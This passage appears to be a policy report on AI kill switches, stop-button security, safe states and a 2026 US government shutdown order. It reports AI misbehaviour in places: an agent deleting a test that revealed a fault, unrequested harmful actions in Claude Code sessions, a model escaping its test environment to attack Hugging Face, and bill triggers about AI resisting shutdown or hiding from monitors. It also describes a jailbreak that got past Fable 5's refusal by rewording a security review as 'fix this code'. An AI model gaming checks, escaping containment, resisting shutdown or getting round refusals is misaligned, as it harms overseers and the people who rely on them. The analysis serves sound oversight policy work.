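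The equipment responded to the signal regardless of who sent it. This was a weakness, but its purpose was to let a driver who sees a lorry stuck on the track warn other trains without first typing a password. Designers of a stop button for an AI system face the same choice, since each check that keeps outsiders from using the button could also delay someone with a good reason to press it.

The Polish case shows that people will abuse an unprotected stop even when they have little obvious to gain. It also shows how much a safe state can limit the damage, because a train that brakes normally is usually safer than one out of control. The case is weak evidence about AI systems that require a login, since nobody had to get past a login to stop the trains.

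Since the late 1990s, US federal rules have required many freight trains to have a two-way link to a device on the last car, which lets the driver apply the brakes from the rear in an emergency. In July 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that the link did too little to verify who was sending a command. An outsider could in principle stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail.

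CISA knew of no case of anyone exploiting the weakness. One of its officials said that an attacker would need access to the rail lines, specialised equipment and detailed technical knowledge. The case is relevant to override laws because the weakness lasted so long. Neil Smith, one of the researchers who reported it, said he had found it in 2012, and the railways were still planning replacement equipment when CISA issued its warning 13 years later.

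The devices are hard to fix partly because they are spread across a national fleet and the equipment at both ends of a train has to work together. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers could correct a faulty stop function in far fewer places, but a manufacturer that had put the same function into thousands of robots would face a problem more like that of the railways. The two rail cases don't justify abolishing emergency brakes, but they are a reason to secure a stop function before installing it widely.

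### The Salt Typhoon intrusions into wiretap systems

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires US telephone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024 it emerged that a hacking group known as Salt Typhoon, which US officials link to the Chinese government, had broken into several of these companies and gained access to systems used for such wiretaps. In a joint statement that November, the FBI and CISA said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement.

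This breach is stronger evidence than either rail case that a capable attacker will seek out access built for the authorities. A wiretap system attracts attackers because it can reveal whom the police are watching. But the mandate is not to blame for the whole breach. Public accounts say the group used known flaws in network equipment and stolen logins, and telephone companies would hold call records even without a wiretap law.

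The intrusions also involved spying rather than stopping a system. The nearest equivalent in the benefits office is a caseworker's right to open applicants' files. An intruder who used her account only to read those files would not change any decisions, so the office might miss the intrusion even if it watched closely for unusual overrides.

### The argument that a required kill switch is a backdoor

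Two opinion articles in the summer of 2026 argued that a legally required kill switch would itself be a security weakness. Both opposed the AI Kill Switch Act, a US House bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow or stop them. In *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, published in the trade publication CyberScoop, Luke O'Grady (2026) wrote that the switch would be a backdoor, which he defined as "a deliberately engineered vulnerability". He expects malicious actors to try to exploit it and defenders to lose more often than not.

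Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argued in *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 29 July) that a kill switch would not fix the problem that worries its supporters and would "invite new risks and dangers" for critical infrastructure. They would prefer lawmakers to concentrate on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience.

The Washington Examiner article opens with an imaginary AI that attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. A switch that depends on those passwords would be useless, but the developer could keep the switch on separate equipment with credentials that the AI cannot change. The scenario is therefore a better reason to require an independent switch than to require none.

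O'Grady's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but attached a "Law Enforcement Access Field" that would let the government decrypt them. In his account, researchers found a flaw in 1994 that let unauthorised parties exploit the backdoor.

The flaw in the Clipper chip that Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories published in 1994 let users keep the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. It did not let a stranger listen to their calls. The closest AI equivalent would be a developer or customer who disabled a required shutdown mechanism and kept using the model. The Clipper flaw is better evidence that a mandated control may fail when the authorities need it than that outsiders will take it over.

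Critics of the Clipper Chip also feared that someone might steal the decryption keys the government would hold. This fear is closer to O'Grady's worry about kill switches, but the chip never became popular enough to test it seriously. The Salt Typhoon intrusions are a better precedent.

O'Grady acknowledges that the comparison is limited in one respect, because the Clipper Chip weakened the confidentiality of messages, while a kill switch threatens the availability of an AI system. An attacker who steals a means of eavesdropping may use it unnoticed for months, but customers will notice a shutdown at once, and the company can start looking for the cause. An attacker who only slowed the system down would be harder to detect, because customers might mistake the slowdown for an ordinary technical fault.

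### Replies from the bill and from existing practice

The AI Kill Switch Act, as its sponsors describe it, would leave the switch with the company, whereas the Clipper Chip would have given the government its own way into people's calls. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers would have to "maintain the technical capability" to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. The government could order them to use it. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) likewise reported that the companies would create the capacity. An attacker who broke into the Department of Homeland Security would therefore not automatically gain control of an AI model.

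Companies that host their own models can also cut off access without such a law. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect closed the models to everyone, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports. The bill did not yet exist, so an attacker who could hijack the ability to cut off access after the bill became law could presumably have done so before.

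Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that some AI companies are already building emergency brakes on their own, although researchers do not know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

For hosted models, at least, these replies answer the claim that a mandate would create a backdoor where none existed, but they do not show that it would leave security unchanged. At present, shutting down a large service might require several engineers to work through separate controls. If a law leads the company to combine those controls into one fast command, an attacker needs access only to that command. The speed required for emergencies would also help the attacker.

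A duty to obey shutdown orders also gives attackers a reason to impersonate the government. They might send the company a forged order instead of breaking into its servers. In Ditz and colleagues' model, this would be an attack through a superior. The company could confirm an order through a contact it already knows, though this would cause some delay. Checking that an order is real would take far less time than arguing about whether it is lawful.

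O'Grady argues more broadly that Congress is making the same mistake with computer chips, because another proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require a kill switch in the chips themselves. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the proposal, says the act explicitly forbids kill switches and backdoors. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also says the draft avoids language suggesting mandatory kill switches.

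O'Grady's earlier critique, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*, describes the bill more carefully. According to the critique, the bill would order the Commerce Department to assess whether chips need further security mechanisms, possibly including a kill switch. The assessment would not itself require a kill switch, though a critic could reasonably see it as a step towards requiring one. The bill's main duty is to verify where a chip is, which could create vulnerabilities of its own without giving anyone the power to turn the chip off.

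### Where a mandate adds real exposure

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is unclear what a kill switch would shut off. The security risk depends largely on this. An attacker gains much less from a command that suspends one customer's agents than from one that stops every copy of a model, even if both satisfy a law that requires only the ability to shut a system down. The gain also depends on whether someone could already send such a command remotely, how many people can send it and how many machines will execute it.

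When a company hosts the model and holds the shutdown switch, the added exposure to attack is probably modest. The company can limit it further by keeping the shutdown command off the public internet and giving few people access to it. Customers who use a hosted model to run a water plant or a bank already depend on the company's servers. O'Grady is right that this dependence becomes more dangerous as more essential services adopt AI agents, but repealing a shutdown law would not remove it.

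The switch is more exposed to attack when more organisations can use it. The campaign group ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* proposes that governments as well as companies have kill switches, and suggests that there could be an international one. Suppose any holder of a switch can act alone, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of losing its credentials to an attacker. With ten holders, the chance that at least one loses its credentials in a given year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent, and with 50 it is almost 40 per cent.

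More holders do make it harder to block a shutdown, because an attacker would have to lock out all ten organisations instead of one. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on whether a false shutdown or a blocked one would do more harm, which will differ between a chatbot and a system that is already attacking other computers.

Controls inside chips would create a different risk. Slashdot describes a 2024 proposal under which a chip would slow down or stop unless a regulator periodically renewed its digital licence. The same report suggests that a badly implemented version could become a target for criminals. An attacker could slow or stop chips by blocking renewals for long enough, without forging a stop command. An ordinary failure at the regulator could have the same effect. A long grace period would reduce that danger but make the licence less useful in an emergency.

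The backdoor argument is strongest for AI that runs on equipment outside the developer's control. If a hospital runs a model on its own isolated computers, the developer may have no way to stop it remotely. A law requiring the developer to have that power would mean adding a connection that outsiders could attack. Someone with a copy of a downloadable model may also be able to remove the override mechanism, so the law could leave honest users exposed without stopping the people it was meant to control.

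Sammy Azdoufal asked Claude Code to build an app that would let him drive a new robot vacuum with a games controller. The Washington Post's *How to Win the Cyberwar Against AI-Powered Hackers* (2026) reports that a flaw in how the system checked identity gave him access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, including their live cameras and microphones. The published account describes access to the machines, not a shutdown, and no kill-switch law had required the remote connection. But meeting a stop requirement by connecting every device to one central service could expose all of them to the same kind of flaw.

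Article 14 does not require a provider to do this. For a factory robot, the required stop can be a physical button beside the machine, which an attacker would have to enter the factory to press. Similarly, a power station could have complied with Montana's original bill by having a switch in its own control room.

Cutting off a data centre's electricity may not be an adequate substitute for a built-in switch. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do this quickly enough. On-site backup power also kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their connection to the grid. The same backup power protects against an outsider who attacks the grid, so weakening it to make shutdowns easier would also help attackers. A switch inside the data centre, on a separate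 circuit and under the operator's control, allows a shutdown without weakening the backup power.

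## When stopping the system does harm

Stopping an AI system can cause harm even when the overseer is honest and the stop button is well protected, because people may depend on what the system was doing. The European Commission's text of Article 14 requires a stopped system to halt in a "safe state" but does not define the term, so providers have to work out what it means for each product.

### What a provider has to specify

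A provider designing the stop needs to know what the system controls, who or what will take over, how quickly they must do so, and what will happen to actions the system leaves unfinished.

A loan-scoring tool is a fairly easy case to halt. Loan officers can assess applications themselves or leave them until the next day, and the applicants suffer a delay. Halting the tool partway through an action needs more care. If it has recorded a loan as approved but has not yet told the payment software to release the money, the customer has a debt on file without having received the loan. If the bank then restarts the tool and it repeats the last batch, some customers might receive the money twice. A safe halt would complete or cancel each application in progress and list the ones the tool had not reached.

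If someone shuts off a car's driving software at speed, something else has to steer and brake until the car stops, and stopping on a level crossing is more dangerous than stopping in a parking bay. Engineers call the goal a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term only means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and does not guarantee that the remaining risk is as low as possible.

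Some processes in hospitals and power grids have to keep running. If staff stop an AI system that adjusts a patient's ventilator, a safe state might be for the ventilator to keep the last settings a doctor approved and sound an alarm, with a nurse taking over within a minute. On a power grid, supply has to match demand from moment to moment. If operators halt an AI system that balances the two, other software or trained staff must be ready to take over immediately. Freezing the system's last instructions might be harmless for ten minutes at night but dangerous in the early evening, when demand is rising quickly.

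### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her, then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. The attempt to pull over was automatic, not a human override, but it shows how hard it is to choose a safe state in advance.

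After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car still or moved it out of traffic, depending on the type of collision. An analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, published by Cruise (2024), found that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so it tried to pull over instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal collision would have triggered. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but because of a map error, the software did not accept this as a stopping place. After standing still for less than a tenth of a second, the car drove about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath.

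The car stopped only because her body resisted its movement and made one wheel turn out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. If it hadn't stopped, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving again. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval before it moved. He suggests that the designers may have wanted cars to get out of the way quickly because Cruise had been criticised for earlier taxis that stopped and blocked traffic.

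Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered all 950 copies of the software. The company said the updated software would have kept the car stationary. Staying still was the right response to this crash, but a rule that a car must never move after a collision would also be unsafe, because a car might come to rest on a railway line.

### The Waymo stoppages of December 2025

Two years later, driverless taxis in San Francisco stood still when they should have moved. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests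 had created a backlog.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that its cars had no notable trouble with the dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests to remote staff rose well above their usual volume, and the staff took longer to answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest.

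A small shortage of staff is enough to cause such delays. If a remote team can answer 20 requests a minute but receives 25, then after ten minutes 50 cars will be waiting, each of which may be blocking an intersection. The last car in the queue will wait two and a half minutes.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) summarised a city hearing on the stoppages in March 2026. It reported that at least three Waymo cars had hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. The SFCTA also reported that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

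Waymo's explanation is plausible and fits the timing, but the evidence for the backlog comes from the company itself. Waymo told the regulator that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as congestion. At the hearing, it declined to say how many remote operators it had for each car. Without that ratio, outsiders cannot tell whether the power cut would have overwhelmed any reasonably sized team or Waymo employed too few people. Fortune (2025) reports that Koopman called the episode a failure of operational management, not of software.

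Waymo introduced the request for confirmation out of caution, as a form of human oversight. Confirmation works well when only one car needs it, but when hundreds of cars request it at once, most of them stand still until someone answers, as instructed. That instruction therefore needs as much thought as the stop button. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests, and a way of notifying cars that an area has lost power so that they send fewer requests. The second change reduces the backlog partly by giving people fewer decisions to check.

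When Waymo suspended the service, it told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. This was safer than halting every car where it stood. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that some stalled taxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. Stopping a whole fleet may therefore be unsafe even when the same stop would be safe for a single car.

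### Spurious trips and bypassed safeguards

Refineries and chemical plants have long used automatic systems that shut down a process when it becomes dangerous. According to the textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems*, these systems can fail in two ways. They can shut down the process when nothing is wrong, which engineers call a spurious trip, or they can do nothing when they are needed. Industry standards call a spurious trip a "safe failure", but the textbook says there is nothing safe about it.

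Designers usually make a safety system shut the plant down if a component breaks or the power fails, because a needless shutdown is better than an undetected danger. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (Jigar, Liu and Lundteigen, 2016) explains that this design can make the system prone to shutting down a healthy plant.

Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* lists several harms from needless shutdowns. The plant loses production, shutting down and restarting put stress on the equipment, and an accident is more likely during the restart. False alarms can also make operators lose confidence in the safety system. The Petro Solutions' *What is the Spurious Trip?* says operators may then bypass it. It adds that IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, requires designers to specify a maximum rate of spurious trips. Article 14 sets no such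 requirement for AI systems.

People do bypass safeguards that get in their way. Germany's statutory accident insurers surveyed 839 people, mostly workplace safety specialists, between 2020 and 2022. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, respondents estimated that workers had defeated the safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines, including 10 per cent where they had done so permanently. An earlier study, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), drew on about 1,000 experts and examined about 200 machines. According to DGUV, those experts estimated that safeguards had been defeated on 37 per cent of machines or more.

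These figures are estimates, and the later survey recruited its respondents partly through social media, so the difference between the two may not reflect a real decline. The survey does not show that false stops were the main cause. Respondents most often said that workers defeated safeguards while finding and clearing faults, when a guard can keep them from seeing or moving the part they need to repair. But the results suggest that inconvenience matters. About 45 per cent said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, compared with 15 per cent for devices such as light barriers, which hinder work less.

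Just over half of the respondents recalled a case in which a superior knew that someone had defeated a safeguard. In companies that tolerated the practice, an estimated 33 per cent of machines were affected, compared with 22.9 per cent elsewhere.

Something similar could happen at the benefits office. Suppose its software halts all payments whenever fraud scores rise sharply, and harmless changes in the data trigger this three times in a month. Staff who had to explain the missing payments to angry families will want to raise the threshold or switch the check off. If they do, the office will have no automatic protection when the scores really are wrong.

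### Where to interrupt an AI service

Overseers can avoid some of this harm by stopping less of the system. In November 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), which explains that people can interrupt an AI service at several levels, from the chips and buildings it runs on to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical control to carry out a stop. An owner may be neither the AI's developer nor the organisation using it.

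The table applies this idea to a benefits office whose screening tool relies on a model hosted by another company.

| What someone halts | Who could do it | Who loses service |
|---|---|---|
| The screening tool | The benefits office | The office's applicants |
| The office's access to the model | The company hosting the model | Users of any of the office's software that needs the model |
| A network connection to the host's servers | A network operator | Every customer who relies on that connection |
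| The data centre | The data centre's operator | Every customer with software running there, including those who never use the model |

Each level also allows narrow and broad actions. A network operator could block one address or many, and a data centre operator could disconnect one chip or the whole building. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader actions may cause more collateral damage. The June 2026 order that closed two Anthropic models to everyone is an example.

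A narrow stop is not always enough. Blocking one account may stop a criminal from misusing a commercial model, but an AI agent that has escaped from its test environment may be running in places its developer does not know about, and stopping it could require several owners to act together. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore suggest that whoever orders a stop should first ask where the incident originates, what the least disruptive measure to end it would be, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked.

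Those questions take time to answer during an emergency. The benefits office could answer some of them beforehand by keeping a list of the companies its tool depends on, with a phone number for each that someone answers at night.

### Backup and rehearsal

The harm a stop does also depends on how well people can manage without the system. Suppose the benefits office receives 40 applications a day and its caseworkers can process 50 with the system but only 10 without it. A five-day stop would leave 150 applications waiting. Once the system was back, the office could clear 10 of them a day on top of its normal work, so catching up would take three weeks.

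The office could keep more staff, but that would use up much of the money the system was supposed to save. It would be cheaper to identify the families who cannot wait and pay them provisionally while everyone else's application is delayed. A second AI system could also take over, but it would need to run on a different model and in a different data centre, because one stop might otherwise disable both.

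People may become less reliable as a backup if they no longer do the work, although the colonoscopy studies had conflicting results on this. An office that wants caseworkers to be able to take over from the system could have them process some files without it every month. This would keep them in practice and show how many files they can handle without it.

Written plans can fail when nobody has practised them. Cruise had a playbook for serious incidents, but an employee told investigators that staff had abandoned it on the night of the crash because it was "too manually intensive". Remote staff saw within seconds that the pedestrian was on the car's bonnet and that the car was pulling over, but the crisis team only learned of the dragging from a message at 3:45 the next morning. Koopman recommends regular practice and a script for passing information between teams.

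Before the power cut, Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. But city officials complained at the hearing that the company was slow to respond to them, taking almost an hour in one case. Training first responders is of limited use if nobody is free to answer their calls, so a realistic rehearsal would have to include many calls at once.

Lawmakers have begun to require some of this planning. Texas is introducing rules that require robotaxi operators to have emergency response plans, after cars blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). McEachran (2026) argues in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that organisations that only use AI need plans too, because a shutdown aimed at a developer could disrupt its customers' work around the world.

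### When waiting does more harm

Supporters of rapid shutdowns could object that this care is itself dangerous. If an AI agent is attacking a hospital's computers, spending an hour looking for the least disruptive way to stop it may do more harm than an unnecessary shutdown would.

Whether to stop at once or check first depends on the numbers. Suppose an alarm has a probability *p* of being real, and a real problem does *h* units of harm per minute until someone stops the system. A check takes *t* minutes and reliably identifies false alarms. An unnecessary stop does *C* units of harm. Checking first causes *pht* units of additional harm on average and avoids (1 − *p*)*C*, so it is better to stop at once when:

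*pht* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Suppose an alarm has a 20 per cent chance of being real, checking it takes ten minutes, and an unnecessary stop does 1,000 units of harm. The overseer should then stop the system at once if a real problem would do more than 400 units of harm per minute. A factory robot swinging towards a worker would easily exceed that threshold, but a benefits system that may be overpaying a few families probably would not, since the office can correct the payments later.

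Good preparation lowers the threshold for stopping at once. If a backup system cuts the harm of an unnecessary stop from 1,000 units to 100, stopping at once becomes the better choice above 40 units per minute. People who want fast shutdowns therefore have good reason to support spending on backup systems.

The robotaxi cases partly support the objection. Waymo took nearly an hour to suspend its service after requests began to pile up. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he called Waymo's chief executive to ask that the cars be taken off the road after hearing that some were blocking emergency vehicles. An earlier suspension would probably have left fewer cars at dark intersections.

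Cruise kept its driverless cars on California's roads for three weeks after the crash, until the state suspended its permits. Cruise later estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only a little over five million miles, so another such collision within three weeks was unlikely. But the company did not have that estimate on the morning after the crash, and its passengers could have taken ordinary taxis. Given what it knew then, Cruise should have paused the fleet while engineers investigated.

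The calculation holds only if stopping the system ends the harm, and sometimes it doesn't. Cruise's car responded almost instantly after hitting the pedestrian, and waiting a few seconds for remote staff could have spared her further injury. A fast response helps only if the designers have chosen the right safe state for the situation.

Engineers can sometimes combine a fast stop with a slower one. A case study in the refining magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) describes a safety system that protects steam equipment from overheating at a British refinery. The system has two temperature limits, with a delay at the lower one to give the ordinary controls time to correct a less severe fault. In simulations, this avoided unnecessary shutdowns without weakening the protection.

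An AI company could similarly suspend a suspicious account at once, and halt the whole service if the harmful activity continued after a few minutes. If an agent might be copying itself to other computers, even a few minutes could be too long, and the company would have to stop more than that account from the start.

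## Government power to order a shutdown

A government can also order the company running an AI system to restrict it or switch it off. Such an order can affect far more people than a stop button in one office. The officials who issue it may know less about the system than the company does, and may have political reasons for wanting it stopped.

The main case so far is the order that the US Commerce Department sent to Anthropic in June 2026. The department used export controls, which are meant to restrict foreign access to sensitive goods and technology, and did not rely on any law about human override. Anyone who argues that a shutdown law would give governments a dangerous new power therefore has to consider the power they already have.

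### The order of 12 June 2026

The department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived and including Anthropic's own employees, from Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5. It gave no details of the security concern. Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer and left its other models running.

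The company had no practical way to comply more narrowly. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, points out that people sign up for such services without stating their nationality and can easily disguise their location. Even reliable location data would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States.

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

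According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach certain countries' military intelligence services.

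Commerce stretched its authority in at least two ways. It had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from the model's source code or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), as controlled technology. It also treated remote use of the model as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought Commerce lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

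### The dispute over the facts

The two sides agree that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagree about how serious it was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account, as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. In his account, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that Sacks said made a cyber weapon operable. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only when the company refused.

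Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), the company also said it had received a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details.

Anthropic gave the research paper behind the dispute to Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert. In CEPA's account of the paper, the researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security problems. The model refused, so they asked it to "fix this code" instead. Moussouris concluded that the export controls harmed American cybersecurity, because defenders need to find and repair flaws every day.

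Her point about defenders is sound, but an attacker can also exploit a flaw that the model finds while repairing code. How much Fable 5 added to what other models could do matters more, because withdrawing it gave little protection if GPT-5.5 was just as useful to an attacker. Outsiders cannot easily judge this, since Commerce sent its order privately and Anthropic chose the expert who reviewed the paper.

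### Effects and withdrawal of the order

The order removed a tool that some security teams used for defence. Rozenshtein warned that export controls might also shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. On 26 June, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and "certain trusted partners" from the restrictions on Mythos 5. These partners included American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

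Commerce lifted the remaining controls on the evening of 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) put the interruption at 18 days. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic made several commitments, including to look proactively for security problems.

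There were reasons to suspect political retaliation. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American company, and the two were still in court in June. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

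Other facts fit an honest but hasty decision. The warning reportedly came from Amazon, which competes with Anthropic but is also a major investor in it. CEPA reports that OpenAI limited the release of its most advanced model after the White House raised similar concerns. The government also withdrew the order in less than three weeks, which would be odd if it meant to cripple Anthropic.

Commerce made the decision in a way that gives outsiders little help in choosing between these explanations. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments would have reviewed an application for an ordinary export licence. Kessler said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Gregory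 Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made policy through private letters to single companies.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Six weeks after the order, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), which would create a dedicated shutdown power. The Secretary of Homeland Security would hold that power, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA. Lieu's office said Commerce had been forced to "awkwardly use an export law".

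The bill covers AI systems developed using computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. It may therefore not apply to a company that only publishes a model for download. The Secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. The bill lists factors to consider, such as the burden on small businesses, but does not limit how much the Secretary can change the definitions.

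Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would write the detailed rules and would have to consider a graduated approach, in which a company might first slow the model, disable one capability or move customers to an older version. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

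The government could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
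- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The required action would have to be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy. The company would then have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. CISA would check compliance by audit or inspection, and the Secretary would report to Congress on the incident, the company and the action ordered.

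A company would have 48 hours after receiving an order to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days of the request, the bill would treat the request as denied. The company would also have 60 days after receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. For a company that earns $500 million a year from the technology, 25 days of the maximum fine would equal a year of that revenue. A much larger company could more easily afford to refuse while it waited for a court. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day, although the bill exempts trivial or technical ones that a company corrects within 30 days.

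The U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as introduced on 23 July 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### When the bill's triggers would apply

The bill's triggers are too narrow in some places and too broad in others. Lieu's office said the bill addressed two recent incidents, the June order and the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is doubtful that either would clearly meet the triggers.

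In the Hugging Face case, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and attacked the platform. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing. The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the model left its controlled environment, and OpenAI could reply that it was all part of a test. A court might well agree with the government, but a company could use the ambiguity to delay compliance in an emergency.

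The Fable 5 jailbreak fits even less well. In the published accounts, people tricked the model into doing something it would otherwise have refused to do. Nobody reported that it had resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from its monitors or caused serious damage. The Secretary might still argue that a model writing attack code against Anthropic's wishes was pursuing an unintended goal, but on a more natural reading, the bill would not have authorised the June order.

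The same phrase about unintended goals also makes the bill too broad. If a programmer tells an AI agent to fix a fault and the agent deletes the test that revealed it, the agent has arguably pursued a goal that its operator did not intend. The bill gives examples of more serious behaviour, such as disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, but introduces them with "including", so the list is not exhaustive. Minor incidents like this may be common, since Anthropic found even seriously harmful unrequested actions in some Claude Code sessions.

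Companies would also have to report each covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. An honest company would give the government a list of its own incidents, and a hostile administration could use one of them as grounds for an order. The bill sets no limit on how old the incident can be. The duty to act proportionately would make it hard to justify a complete shutdown over a deleted test, but the risk of an order could still discourage companies from reporting minor incidents.

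### What would restrain an order made in bad faith

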